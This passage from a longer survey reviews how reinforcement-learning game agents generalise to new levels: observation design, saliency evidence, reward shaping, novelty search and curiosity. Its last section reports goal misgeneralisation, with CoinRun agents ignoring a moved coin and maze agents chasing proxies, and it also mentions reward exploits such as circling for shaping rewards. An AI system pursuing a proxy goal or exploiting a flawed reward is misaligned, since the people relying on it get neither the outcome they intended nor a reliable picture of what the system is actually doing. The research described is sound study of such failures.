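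Another experiment replaced the pixels with tile codes. The program samples ten pixels from each tile, compares them with a dictionary of tiles from the training levels, and gives the network the code of the closest match. The network no longer has to learn what a monster looks like. But a new object on a later level receives the code of whichever known tile it most resembles, so the agent may mistake a new enemy for something harmless. The method also relies on objects moving one whole tile at a time.

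In the game GoldDigger, the character collects jewels and avoids or kills monsters. The researchers trained agents on two levels and tested them on three others. They made each test level by changing one tile of a training level, changing several tiles, or joining the top half of one training level to the bottom half of the other. These are average scores for agents trained with PPO.

| Observation | Training levels | One tile changed | Several tiles changed | Halves joined |
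|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map, pixels | 36 | 31 | 33 | 7 |
| Both views, pixels | 74 | 43 | 51 | 62 |
| Whole map, tile codes | 72 | 37 | 89 | 47 |
| Both views, tile codes | 74 | 51 | 96 | 128 |

Adding the local view or the tile codes doubled the score on the training levels. All agents trained for only a million steps, so part of the improvement came from faster learning. The last three rows give the best evidence about transfer because those agents scored about the same in training, but the ones with both views and tile codes did best on every new level.

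The result did not hold for every algorithm. With A2C, an agent with both views and tile codes averaged 150 points on one training level but −1 on the test level made by changing several of its tiles. How the agent picked actions also mattered, as in Keshari's experiments. On the same test level, a deep Q-learning agent with both views scored −1.2 when it always took its highest-rated action and 105.8 when it sometimes took others. Hu and colleagues explain that a new wall trapped the character in a corner.

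A clear view of the level may do little to help an agent on new levels. In WaterPuzzle, a maze with one key and one door, a PPO agent with a tile-coded map earned the full 15 points on both training levels but none on the three new ones. No learning agent scored on the level with one changed tile, although the researchers describe the game as extremely easy for people. They think the agents had learned the winning path through each training maze.

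Hu and colleagues also report that their agents usually beat one built with Ye and colleagues' method in GoldDigger and in a game about guarding treasure. But they trained that agent, like their own, for a million steps, whereas Ye and colleagues used 200 to 400 million frames. The comparison therefore shows which agent learned more in a short time, but it is weak evidence of which view transfers better.

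An agent with both views and tile codes won the GVGAI learning competition in 2020, with 10 victories in 180 attempts. The random player came second with 4. The winner had also trained on extra levels that its designers made by hand, so the views may not explain the whole difference.

### Misleading parts of the screen

When a familiar level always starts the same way, an agent can replay a memorised sequence of button presses using only the on-screen timer. The timer doesn't help it decide whether to jump when the level is unfamiliar.

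*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) examined agents trained on the 47 Sonic levels from OpenAI's benchmark, using saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and score display in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and textures in the background. The background scrolls left as Sonic moves right, so it also indicates his progress.

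The researchers then trained an agent that could see only the corner display. It still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the same target as agents that saw the full image. In another test, they covered the display with a black rectangle throughout training. The average reward on the 11 test levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a larger one. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the improvement is probably real.

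The effect of removing the display was small compared with the gap between training and test rewards. Even without the display, agents that had earned 5,000 in training earned about a quarter of that or less on new levels, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the test runs began at various points in the levels. With the display removed, an agent can still use other false cues, such as the clouds.

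Song and colleagues reproduced the problem in a simple control task with no graphics. Each observation had 100 numbers that meant the same thing on every level and 1,000 that the program scrambled differently for each level. On a single training level, either set was enough to work out the right action. If $a_{\text{shared}}$ is the action computed from the first set and $a_{\text{level}}$ the action computed from the second, the policy

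$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{shared}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{level}}$$

is perfect in training for any value of $\alpha$. On a new level, $a_{\text{level}}$ is wrong, and only $\alpha = 1$ remains safe. The training reward cannot distinguish between these policies, just as it could not distinguish the sign from the cloud in the fork game.

The researchers prove that, in a one-step version of the task, gradient descent from random starting weights always leaves some dependence on the scrambled numbers. In experiments on the full task, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of how many scrambled numbers there were. Adding layers to the network reduced the gap, even though the layers were linear and the deeper network could represent only the policies that a single layer could. A network's structure can therefore influence which of several equally rewarded policies it learns.

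Saliency maps alone are weaker evidence than these training experiments. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports a test in which researchers added pixels at the top of the screen to show an expert's preferred move. Saliency maps clearly distinguished agents that had learned to copy this hint from agents whose hint pixels were random. But in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), different changes to the displayed score reduced agents' performance by different amounts, while the saliency maps looked much the same. When a saliency map highlights the score display, the agent may depend on it, but researchers need to alter the display to find out whether it does.

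The same display can mislead a network that learns the reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined networks that predict the reward from images of Atari games. In Seaquest, the network relied most on the displayed score, which is an easy shortcut because it changes as soon as the player earns points. When the score was missing, the network's predictions became much noisier. In Breakout, the network relied on the ball, and removing the score made no difference.

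### Removing or disturbing false cues

Designers can cover a misleading display by hand if they know about it, but image augmentation doesn't require them to identify each cue. During training, the program randomly shifts, crops or recolours the images, and the agent has to play well with all the versions. A rule that depends on one pixel in a particular place then often fails, which makes it less useful.

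Augmentation can also steady the agent's estimates of value. Ye and colleagues describe a method by Kostrikov and colleagues that makes $K$ altered copies of each image and averages the Q-values:

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(\text{copy}_k(s), a).$$

Random errors that differ between copies partly cancel out. Ye and colleagues report that augmentation methods of this period achieved the best results then known on most of a set of simulated control tasks, but those results do not show how well an agent copes with a new platform layout. The closest evidence for CoinRun is the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, but it combined partly masked images with a penalty on large weights, so the effect of masking alone is unknown.

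The designer still has to choose alterations that leave the right action unchanged. Random colours would do harm in a game where a red key opens only the red door. Mirroring the image would make a correct move to the right wrong, unless the program also swapped the left and right buttons. Shifting the image slightly is safer, but it doesn't stop an agent from reading the timer.

Another approach limits how much of the image can reach the part of the network that chooses the action. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) did this with an attention bottleneck. Their network divides the image into patches, scores how relevant each patch is to the others, and adds up each patch's scores. The controller then acts on the patches with the highest totals. They trained the network by evolution, which suits this design because keeping or discarding whole patches provides little gradient to learn from. Horsch,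 Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, say these agents are better at ignoring distractions.

Horsch and colleagues argue that many methods for removing information may work poorly on new levels because the part of the network that selects what to remove has itself been trained on the training levels. In input masking, for example, one network processes the whole image and produces a mask that dims the pixels it treats as unimportant. The mask can depend on any detail in the image, so it can overfit in the same way as a policy.

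Their alternative puts the masks inside the network. An attention network divides the image into parts and lets information pass between any two of them. In the first layer, the new method decides whether to keep each link by looking only at the two parts it connects. A cloud elsewhere on the screen cannot affect that decision. Later layers combine information from several parts, so the method also penalises the network if too many routes from the image to the output stay open:

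$$\text{penalty} = \left(\alpha - \frac{\text{open routes}}{\text{possible routes}}\right)^2.$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.05, so the penalty was lowest when 5% of the routes were open. Horsch and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games, with ten runs per method. The table gives the average return on unseen levels for four of the games, with the return on the training levels in brackets.

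| Game | Ordinary convolutional network | Attention | Attention with input masking | Sparse masked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 2.19 (6.90) | 3.85 (5.33) | 4.86 (6.81) | 10.95 (13.24) |
| Heist | 1.98 (7.41) | 2.62 (6.46) | 2.74 (5.51) | 4.12 (8.36) |
| Maze | 4.69 (9.26) | 4.88 (5.78) | 4.49 (6.34) | 5.41 (9.77) |
| CoinRun | 8.92 (9.78) | 8.42 (9.68) | 8.21 (9.32) | 8.84 (9.51) |

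Sparse masked attention had a higher average on unseen levels than ordinary attention in all ten games, and beat the convolutional network in every game except CoinRun. Input masking did better than ordinary attention in four games and worse in six, but all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This supports the claim that input masking is unreliable. The wider claim about removing information depends on the argument rather than on experiments, because input masking was the only other such method tested.

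Fewer false cues may explain only part of the improvement. In dodgeball, sparse masking more than doubled the return on the training levels compared with ordinary attention, so the agents also learned the game better. The generalisation gap grew from about 1.5 to 2.3 points. In heist, the three other methods scored below Keshari's random player, so the new method's score of 4.12 is a modest achievement. Horsch and colleagues also used the same training settings for every game, and acknowledge that tuning them could help the weaker methods catch up.

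The right action depends on less of the screen in dodgeball than in maze. In dodgeball, the character mostly has to react to nearby walls, enemies and balls, and every degree of sparsity tested improved results on new levels. In a maze, a wall on the far side can determine which way to turn at the start, so the agent can ignore much less of the screen. The agent with sparse masking nearly mastered its 200 training mazes but did only slightly better than the other agents on new ones.

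A smaller $\alpha$ removes more potential false cues but makes the agent more likely to lose information it needs. Horsch and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked well, but they do not know the ideal value or an efficient way to find it. A designer can compare several values on levels kept out of training. Because those levels influence the choice of value, the designer then needs another set of unseen levels to measure the final result.

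## Experiments that vary the reward

An experimenter can change only the reward and keep the game, its levels and the agent's inputs fixed. This change may affect how well the agent learns its training levels, how well it plays new ones, or both. Most of the experiments below measured only learning on the training levels.

### Extra rewards that keep the best policy

With reward shaping, an agent may collect the extra rewards instead of reaching the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a destination and also earns a reward for keeping its balance. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the reward for arriving. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

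Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, which gives every state a number. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

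$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent has no influence on where it starts, so the extra rewards shift every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping failures to extra rewards that lack this form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: any other kind of addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer can assume something more about the game.

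The condition about the end of the episode is easy to overlook. Suppose a coin at tile 100 is worth 10 points, and the designer adds 0.2 points per tile as a potential, without discounting. One policy always dies at tile 95, while another reaches the coin half the time and otherwise dies at tile 20.

| Policy | Coin only | Extra points kept at the end | Extra points taken back at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
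| Always dies at tile 95 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Reaches the coin half the time | 5 | 17 | 5 |

If the character keeps its distance points when it dies, the policy that never gets the coin ranks first. Setting the final potential to zero removes those points and restores the correct ranking of the policies.

The guarantee also means that potential-based shaping cannot remove the incentive to memorise that Bertran and colleagues describe. On any given level, the extra rewards shift every policy's return by the same amount, so a policy that has memorised the training levels still scores higher on them than a more general one. Shaping can only change which policies the agent finds during training.

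Potential-based shaping can slow learning as well as speed it up, depending on the potential, according to a textbook from the University of Queensland. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested it on a humanoid robot and found that it barely sped up learning compared with ordinary shaping. However, changing the size of the extra rewards affected the result much less than with ordinary shaping, which made them easier to tune.

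### Turning back from a dead end

Distance to the right is an obvious potential for a platform game. Suppose Mario moves one tile per step and stands at the end of a ten-tile dead end. He has to walk ten tiles left to the fork and ten tiles right along the other branch before he reaches new ground.

With $\Phi(s) = x$ and $\gamma = 1$, the agent loses 10 points walking left and regains them walking right. The detour's total reward is zero, but a learner that looks only a few steps ahead counts the loss and not the later gain. Standing still also earns zero, so the detour's running total is lower than that of standing still until step 20, when the two are equal, and higher from step 21.

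Other rewards for progress treat the same walk differently. The table shows the undiscounted points Mario earns if he then covers five tiles of new ground.

| Reward | Ten steps left | Ten steps right | Five steps of new ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in position | −10 | +10 | +5 |
| New furthest point | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| New furthest point, minus 0.5 per step | −5 | −5 | +2.5 |
| Change in walking distance to the exit | +10 | +10 | +5 |

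A reward for the furthest point reached, like the modified one for Sonic, doesn't penalise the detour, but Mario earns nothing for 20 steps. Adding a time penalty, as MarI/O's fitness function does, means the detour lowers his score again. At half a point per step, he loses 10 points over the 20 steps, and each new tile then brings a net gain of only half a point. He has to cover 20 tiles of new ground before he is better off than if the run had ended in the dead end.

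The last reward uses a better potential, the negative length of the shortest walkable route to the exit. Every step out of the dead end shortens this route, so the agent earns a point as soon as it turns round. The University of Queensland textbook uses a simpler potential for a grid world, the number of columns and rows between the agent and the goal. This potential ignores walls, so, like distance to the right, it can penalise the agent for leaving a dead end.

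*Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) measures a problem's difficulty by how many steps a solver has to plan ahead, and proposes potential-based shaping to reduce the computation required. In the dead-end example, replacing position with walking distance reduces the necessary look-ahead from 21 steps to one. A level generator can compute the route for every training level, and the agent doesn't need the reward after training. But on a new level, the agent still has to work out from the screen which branch leads to the exit.

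If the designer leaves $\gamma$ out of the formula and rewards just the change in position, discounting makes the detour lose points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ten steps to the left lose 9.56 points, while the ten steps back to the right gain only 8.65 because they come later, for a net loss of 0.91 points. With the correct formula, walking there and back is worth exactly as much as standing still for 20 steps, whatever the discount factor.

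### Coins, distance and time

A reward that combines several quantities also sets exchange rates between them. Jain scored runs of *Super Mario Bros.* with

$$f = 10 \cdot \text{coins} + 0.1 \cdot \text{distance} - 0.8 \cdot \text{time}.$$

With these weights, a coin adds as much reward as 100 units of distance. A detour that collects one coin increases the total reward if it takes less than 12.5 units of game time. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number would leave the ranking of runs unchanged, so only their ratios matter.

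Jain criticises an earlier formula, distance plus 20 points per coin, for rewarding coins so much that evolution gets stuck near a group of them. But under his own stated weights, a coin is worth 100 units of distance, five times as much as in the earlier formula.

Jain's reported scores suggest that the experiments may have used different weights from those in his formula. He says that finishing the first level takes a fitness of more than 3,000. MarI/O's script gives its bonus in this game at 3,186 pixels, a distance that would earn only about 320 points under Jain's formula. Even without the time penalty, Mario would need about 270 coins to make up the difference. The scores would make sense if each pixel counted for a full point, but a coin would then be worth only ten pixels.

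| Formula | Distance worth one coin | Game time worth one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier formula | 20 | No charge for time |
| Jain's stated weights | 100 | 12.5 |
| The same, with one point per pixel | 10 | 12.5 |

The study compares NEAT with a genetic algorithm that evolves a fixed list of 5,000 moves. Jain reports that the genetic algorithm finished the first four levels 94% of the time, but his plot captions describe only nine successes in 20 runs: five on the first level, one on the second, none on the third and three on the fourth. NEAT succeeded in two of 20 runs, both on the fourth level.

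The study announces a comparison of different weights and a test of transfer to other levels but reports neither, so it cannot show what the coin term contributed. The genetic algorithm's result would probably not transfer anyway, because it is a fixed list of moves that ignores what is on the screen. The *Pokémon Red* experiments, which removed or enlarged one term at a time, give much better evidence of what each part of a composite reward does, but they did not test new levels either.

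An exchange rate can also make an agent appear to generalise badly. Suppose each coin takes 10 units of time to fetch on the training level and 15 on the next. Under Jain's stated weights, the best policy collects the coins on the first level and skips them on the second. The designer may conclude that the agent has forgotten about coins, even though it is following the formula correctly on both levels.

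Language models can write reward formulas, or judge recordings of play in place of a formula. The designer then doesn't have to choose the weights by hand, but the resulting reward still gives coins some weight relative to progress. The designer would need the same kind of ablation to learn how that weight affects the agent's play.

### Selecting for novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, removed the objective from the fitness function altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, selects networks for behaving differently from others. The designer decides what counts as behaviour, for example the place where a run ends. The program then measures the average distance between a new behaviour $x$ and the $k$ most similar ones, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$:

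$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

It looks for these neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive makes evolution less likely to return to old behaviours. NEAT otherwise works as usual, with novelty in place of fitness. The program checks whether a run has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

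Suppose the goal is at tile 60, behind a wall, and three earlier runs ended in a dead end at tiles 48, 50 and 51. One new run ends at tile 49 and another at tile 20, in a side passage that no earlier run entered. A fitness function based on distance to the goal gives the higher score to the run that ended at tile 49. With $k = 3$, that run has a novelty of 1.3, while the run in the side passage has a novelty of 29.7. If the side passage leads round the wall, novelty search is more likely to find the way to the goal.

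Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of NEAT on a simulated robot in two mazes with dead ends near the goal. The robot had six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. One version selected robots for how close they ended to the goal, another for how new their final position was, and the third at random. Each version ran 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

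| Selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for distance-based fitness. On the hard maze, distance to the goal was so misleading that distance-based fitness worked no better than random selection.

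Novelty search still depends on the designer's choices. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could end somewhere new just by driving into the open in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and distance-based fitness in 2. In another test, they described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal, so robots in different parts of the maze could count as behaving alike. The success rate in the original hard maze fell to 11 of 40. Describing behaviour in more detail, by up to 200 positions along the route, did no significant harm.

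Novelty search should have a smaller advantage over ordinary fitness where the fitness function is less deceptive. In a Mario level that is mostly a single corridor, the places where no run has ended yet are mainly further right, so selecting for novelty and selecting for distance favour much the same networks. In the students' coin level with hidden rooms, novelty search and ordinary NEAT found the rooms equally often.

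These experiments measured how reliably evolution solved a given maze, not whether the winning networks could solve others. Novelty search produced smaller networks on the medium maze, with 25 connections on average instead of 67. A smaller network has less room to store details of one maze, which might help it on new mazes, but that would need to be tested.

Go-Explore, an algorithm best known for its results on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, keeps an archive of the places it has reached, not of behaviours. It chooses one of these places, returns to it (for example, by restoring a saved state of the game) and explores from there. This prevents the search from losing track of a promising room that is hard to reach. The search produces a successful sequence of button presses, which a second stage of training turns into a policy that can handle small random disturbances. Handling disturbances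 in the same game is a weaker test of generalisation than playing in rooms the policy has never entered.

### Rewarding surprise

Novelty search scores whole runs. Reinforcement learning can apply a similar idea at every step by giving the agent a "curiosity" reward for outcomes it did not predict.

Predicting the screen pixel by pixel works badly, because leaves moving in the wind would remain surprising forever. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore trained two models side by side. The inverse model sees two consecutive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this, it learns a short numerical description of each screen, $\phi(s)$, which has no reason to include leaves that the agent cannot affect. The forward model uses the current description and the action to predict the next description,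 $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The agent's reward is proportional to the forward model's error:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. As the forward model improves, familiar places stop being surprising and the agent has to go further for its reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested curiosity in a nine-room map of the 3D game *Doom*, where the only other reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, A3C, a close relative of A2C, found the vest in every run with curiosity and in none without it. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two thirds of its runs, while plain A3C and a version that predicted pixels always failed.

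In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They hid the end of each episode from the learning algorithm because it can reveal too much about the game's real objective. In Breakout, for example, an agent can get a high score if it is rewarded only with 1 for every step it stays alive. With no end signal, death takes the agent back to the start, which it can already predict well, so it learns to avoid dying.

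Agents with this form of curiosity outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity was so weakly related to the score that a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often works because people design games so that progress brings something new.

An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It kept learning as it reached each level, so this is evidence of good exploration during training, not of zero-shot transfer.

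### The noisy television

Curiosity fails when something stays unpredictable no matter how much the agent learns. Burda and colleagues showed this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel.

Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels, and the reward is the surprise $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forward model gave to what happened. Even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/8, so every switch earns the agent $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ points forever. The agent earns less each time it walks through an ordinary corridor. The experiments used squared prediction error instead, which also never falls to zero for a random channel.

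Without the television, agents rewarded for both curiosity and reaching the goal typically learned to reach it every time, while agents without the curiosity reward never found it. The television drastically slowed the agents rewarded for curiosity, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

Pathak and colleagues had found that their method could withstand noise. When they replaced 40% of the *Doom* image with random pixels, their agent still found the vest every time, while the version that predicted pixels did much worse. The television result probably differs because the agent can change the channel. Seeing the channel change helps the inverse model guess which action the agent took, so the model's description of the screen has to include something about the picture.

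### Curiosity on later Mario levels

Pathak and colleagues also tested whether training with curiosity on one level prepares an agent for others. They trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* for 1.5 million iterations using only curiosity, and measured how far it got on the next two levels. They tested the policy both unchanged and after further training with curiosity on the new level, and compared it with agents that had trained only on the new level.

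| Agent | Distance on Level 2 | Distance on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Level 1, no further training | 32 | 319 |
| Trained on Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, longer training | 456 (3.5 million) | 42 (5 million) |

Only the top row measures zero-shot transfer. The policy covered a distance of 711 on Level 1 and failed almost immediately on Level 2, but on Level 3 it did much better than agents trained there.

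Further training on Level 2 quickly fixed the failure. Pathak and colleagues conclude that practice on Level 1 helped, because the agent got further than agents that had started on Level 2. But its lead over the agent with the same amount of practice on Level 2 was only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, and its lead over the agent that trained longer was far less than one standard error.

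On Level 3, the agent could not get past a difficult point and already knew everything before that point, so it received almost no reward and slowly got worse with further training. A similar obstacle limited progress on Level 1, where the agent had to press the right keys 15 to 20 times in a row to jump over a pit 38% of the way through the level. Whenever it failed, it died without seeing anything beyond the pit.

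Burda and colleagues repeated the test with PPO and much longer training, and always let the agent keep learning on the new level. They found strong transfer from Level 1-1 to Level 1-2 and weaker transfer to Level 1-3, the opposite of the zero-shot results above.

Both teams attribute the weaker result to a change from a daytime to a night-time colour scheme. Pathak and colleagues describe Level 2 as the dark one, but Burda and colleagues say it is Level 1-3, so the level numbers may not refer to the same layouts in the two studies. The colour change is a plausible explanation because the Obstacle Tower agents coped badly with a new visual style, but the levels also differ in layout, enemies and difficulty. Recolouring a single level would be a better test of the effect of colour.

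### Comparing rewards on new levels

None of these Mario tests included an agent trained on the first level with a reward for distance. They show that some of what a curious agent learns can carry over, but not that it carries over better than what an agent learns when rewarded for moving right. An agent that has learned to run right and jump often might reach 319 on Level 3, whichever reward it was trained with.

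Two experiments come closer by comparing different forms of curiosity. Pathak and colleagues first trained agents on one *Doom* map without any reward from the game, then trained them to find the vest on another map with different textures. With curiosity based on learned descriptions, the agent learned faster and scored higher than one that started from scratch on the second map. With curiosity based on pixels, the agent failed completely. But pixel-based curiosity also failed from the same distant starting point when the agent trained only on the second map, so the problem may have been poor exploration rather than poor transfer.

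Burda and colleagues varied the screen descriptions used to compute the curiosity reward, taking them either from an inverse model that learned them or from a network with fixed random weights. The random network worked nearly as well on the Atari games, where its agents outscored random play in 70% of cases. On Mario, both versions transferred to Level 1-2, but only the learned descriptions transferred to Level 1-3. This suggests that two rewards can be about equally good for training but differ in how useful that training is on a new level. The evidence comes from a single pair of levels, though, and Burda and colleagues say the finding needs more analysis. The agents also kept training on the new level, so the experiment measured how quickly they adapted.

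The robot experiments on evolutionary bilevel reward shaping are more direct evidence that the reward can affect transfer, but they did not involve game levels.

Reward shaping can also transfer experience from one task to another. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues use a policy learned on an old task to shape the reward on a new one. The method needs only the learned policy, so it works with any algorithm that produces one. This is a way to learn the new task faster, but unlike zero-shot transfer, it requires a reward and further training on that task.

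Shaping might also reduce the memorisation that Raileanu and Fergus attribute to the value function. Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential:

$$V_{\text{shaped}}(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential equalled the value of the opening screen in each of the two ninja levels, the shaped value would be zero in both and the network would have nothing to memorise. A potential based on the walking distance to the exit would come close to matching those values. This is a prediction from the formula. Testing it would require training agents on the same levels with and without the shaping, then scoring them on unseen levels by the original reward.

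## Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the designer rewards the right one. In CoinRun, moving the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level shows whether an agent has learned to seek the coin or just to reach that end.

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin in the same place as in the original game by Cobbe and colleagues. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and got to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

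In the earlier CoinRun experiments, 16,000 training levels were enough for agents to play new levels almost as well as familiar ones. The agents that learned the wrong goal had six times as many. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin would have been at the end of every one.

Langosco and colleagues show only in a chart how often the agents ran past the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with a different way of scoring and give exact figures. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that chose at random among three ways of moving right did almost as well, at 55.50%, because a character that crosses the whole level picks up many coins by accident.

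The agent's lead of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin just behind it. It missed the coin in 41% of levels, but that includes levels where it died or got stuck first, so the share in which it ran past the coin must be lower.

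Langosco and colleagues also placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels. When that share was just 2%, agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original failure, then spread the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level. With this change, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

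Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared screens from training with screens from 50 levels with moved coins, where it received no reward. It produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right. A person chose the coin reward, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of both candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. Unlike the standard agent, these agents had also practised on levels with moved coins, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole improvement.

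### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes where a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. Variety over a small area had been enough in CoinRun, so the amount of variety needed seems to depend on the game.

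A proxy can also be a colour. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 attempts, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line on the way. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer meant, since the training reward fits both "yellow things" and "lines".

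Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents, most of them in two stages with different goals, to reach objects with a particular shape and colour. They then had the agents choose between the two objects in each of 276 pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. The two studies used different mazes, objects and image sizes, so neither result is a general rule.

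The order of training also mattered, because agents continued to favour features of their first goal after learning a second one. If both goals shared a feature, the agents favoured it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a red ring would tend to favour red objects, and would favour rings less than if the cross had been black. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same correct reward and still prefer different objects.

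In the third game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent collects keys and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

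### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that runs past the coin and one that falls into the first pit both get no reward, but for different reasons. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues call it a failure of capability when changing the screen's contrast makes the agent play badly. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent must still play competently, but for something other than the reward. This also differs from the exploits described earlier, such as the CoastRunners boat's high score on a flawed reward, because here the reward is correct and the agent scores badly.

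Distinguishing incompetence from a wrong goal matters because fixing the first can make the second more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers an agent that plans with two models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what earns reward. Improving the world model should make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward model is systematically wrong, the agent also becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

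Langosco and colleagues make the definition precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through a level. One treats the policy as an "agent" that pursues some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule $d$ that turns observations into actions:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

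The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or rule is before anyone sees the agent play. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its return on the new levels is low and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{device}}$.

They tried this on a simple grid with four kinds of path. Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean the explanation fits better.

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agent}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{device}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
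|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly distinguishes pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetent wandering. But the researchers generated these paths themselves, so the table shows that the definition can work, not that the CoinRun agent meets it. The result also depends on which devices the researchers include in the comparison, and here the devices could react only to the type of cell directly in front of them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games, and for CoinRun they rely on watching the agent.

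### Levels that separate two goals

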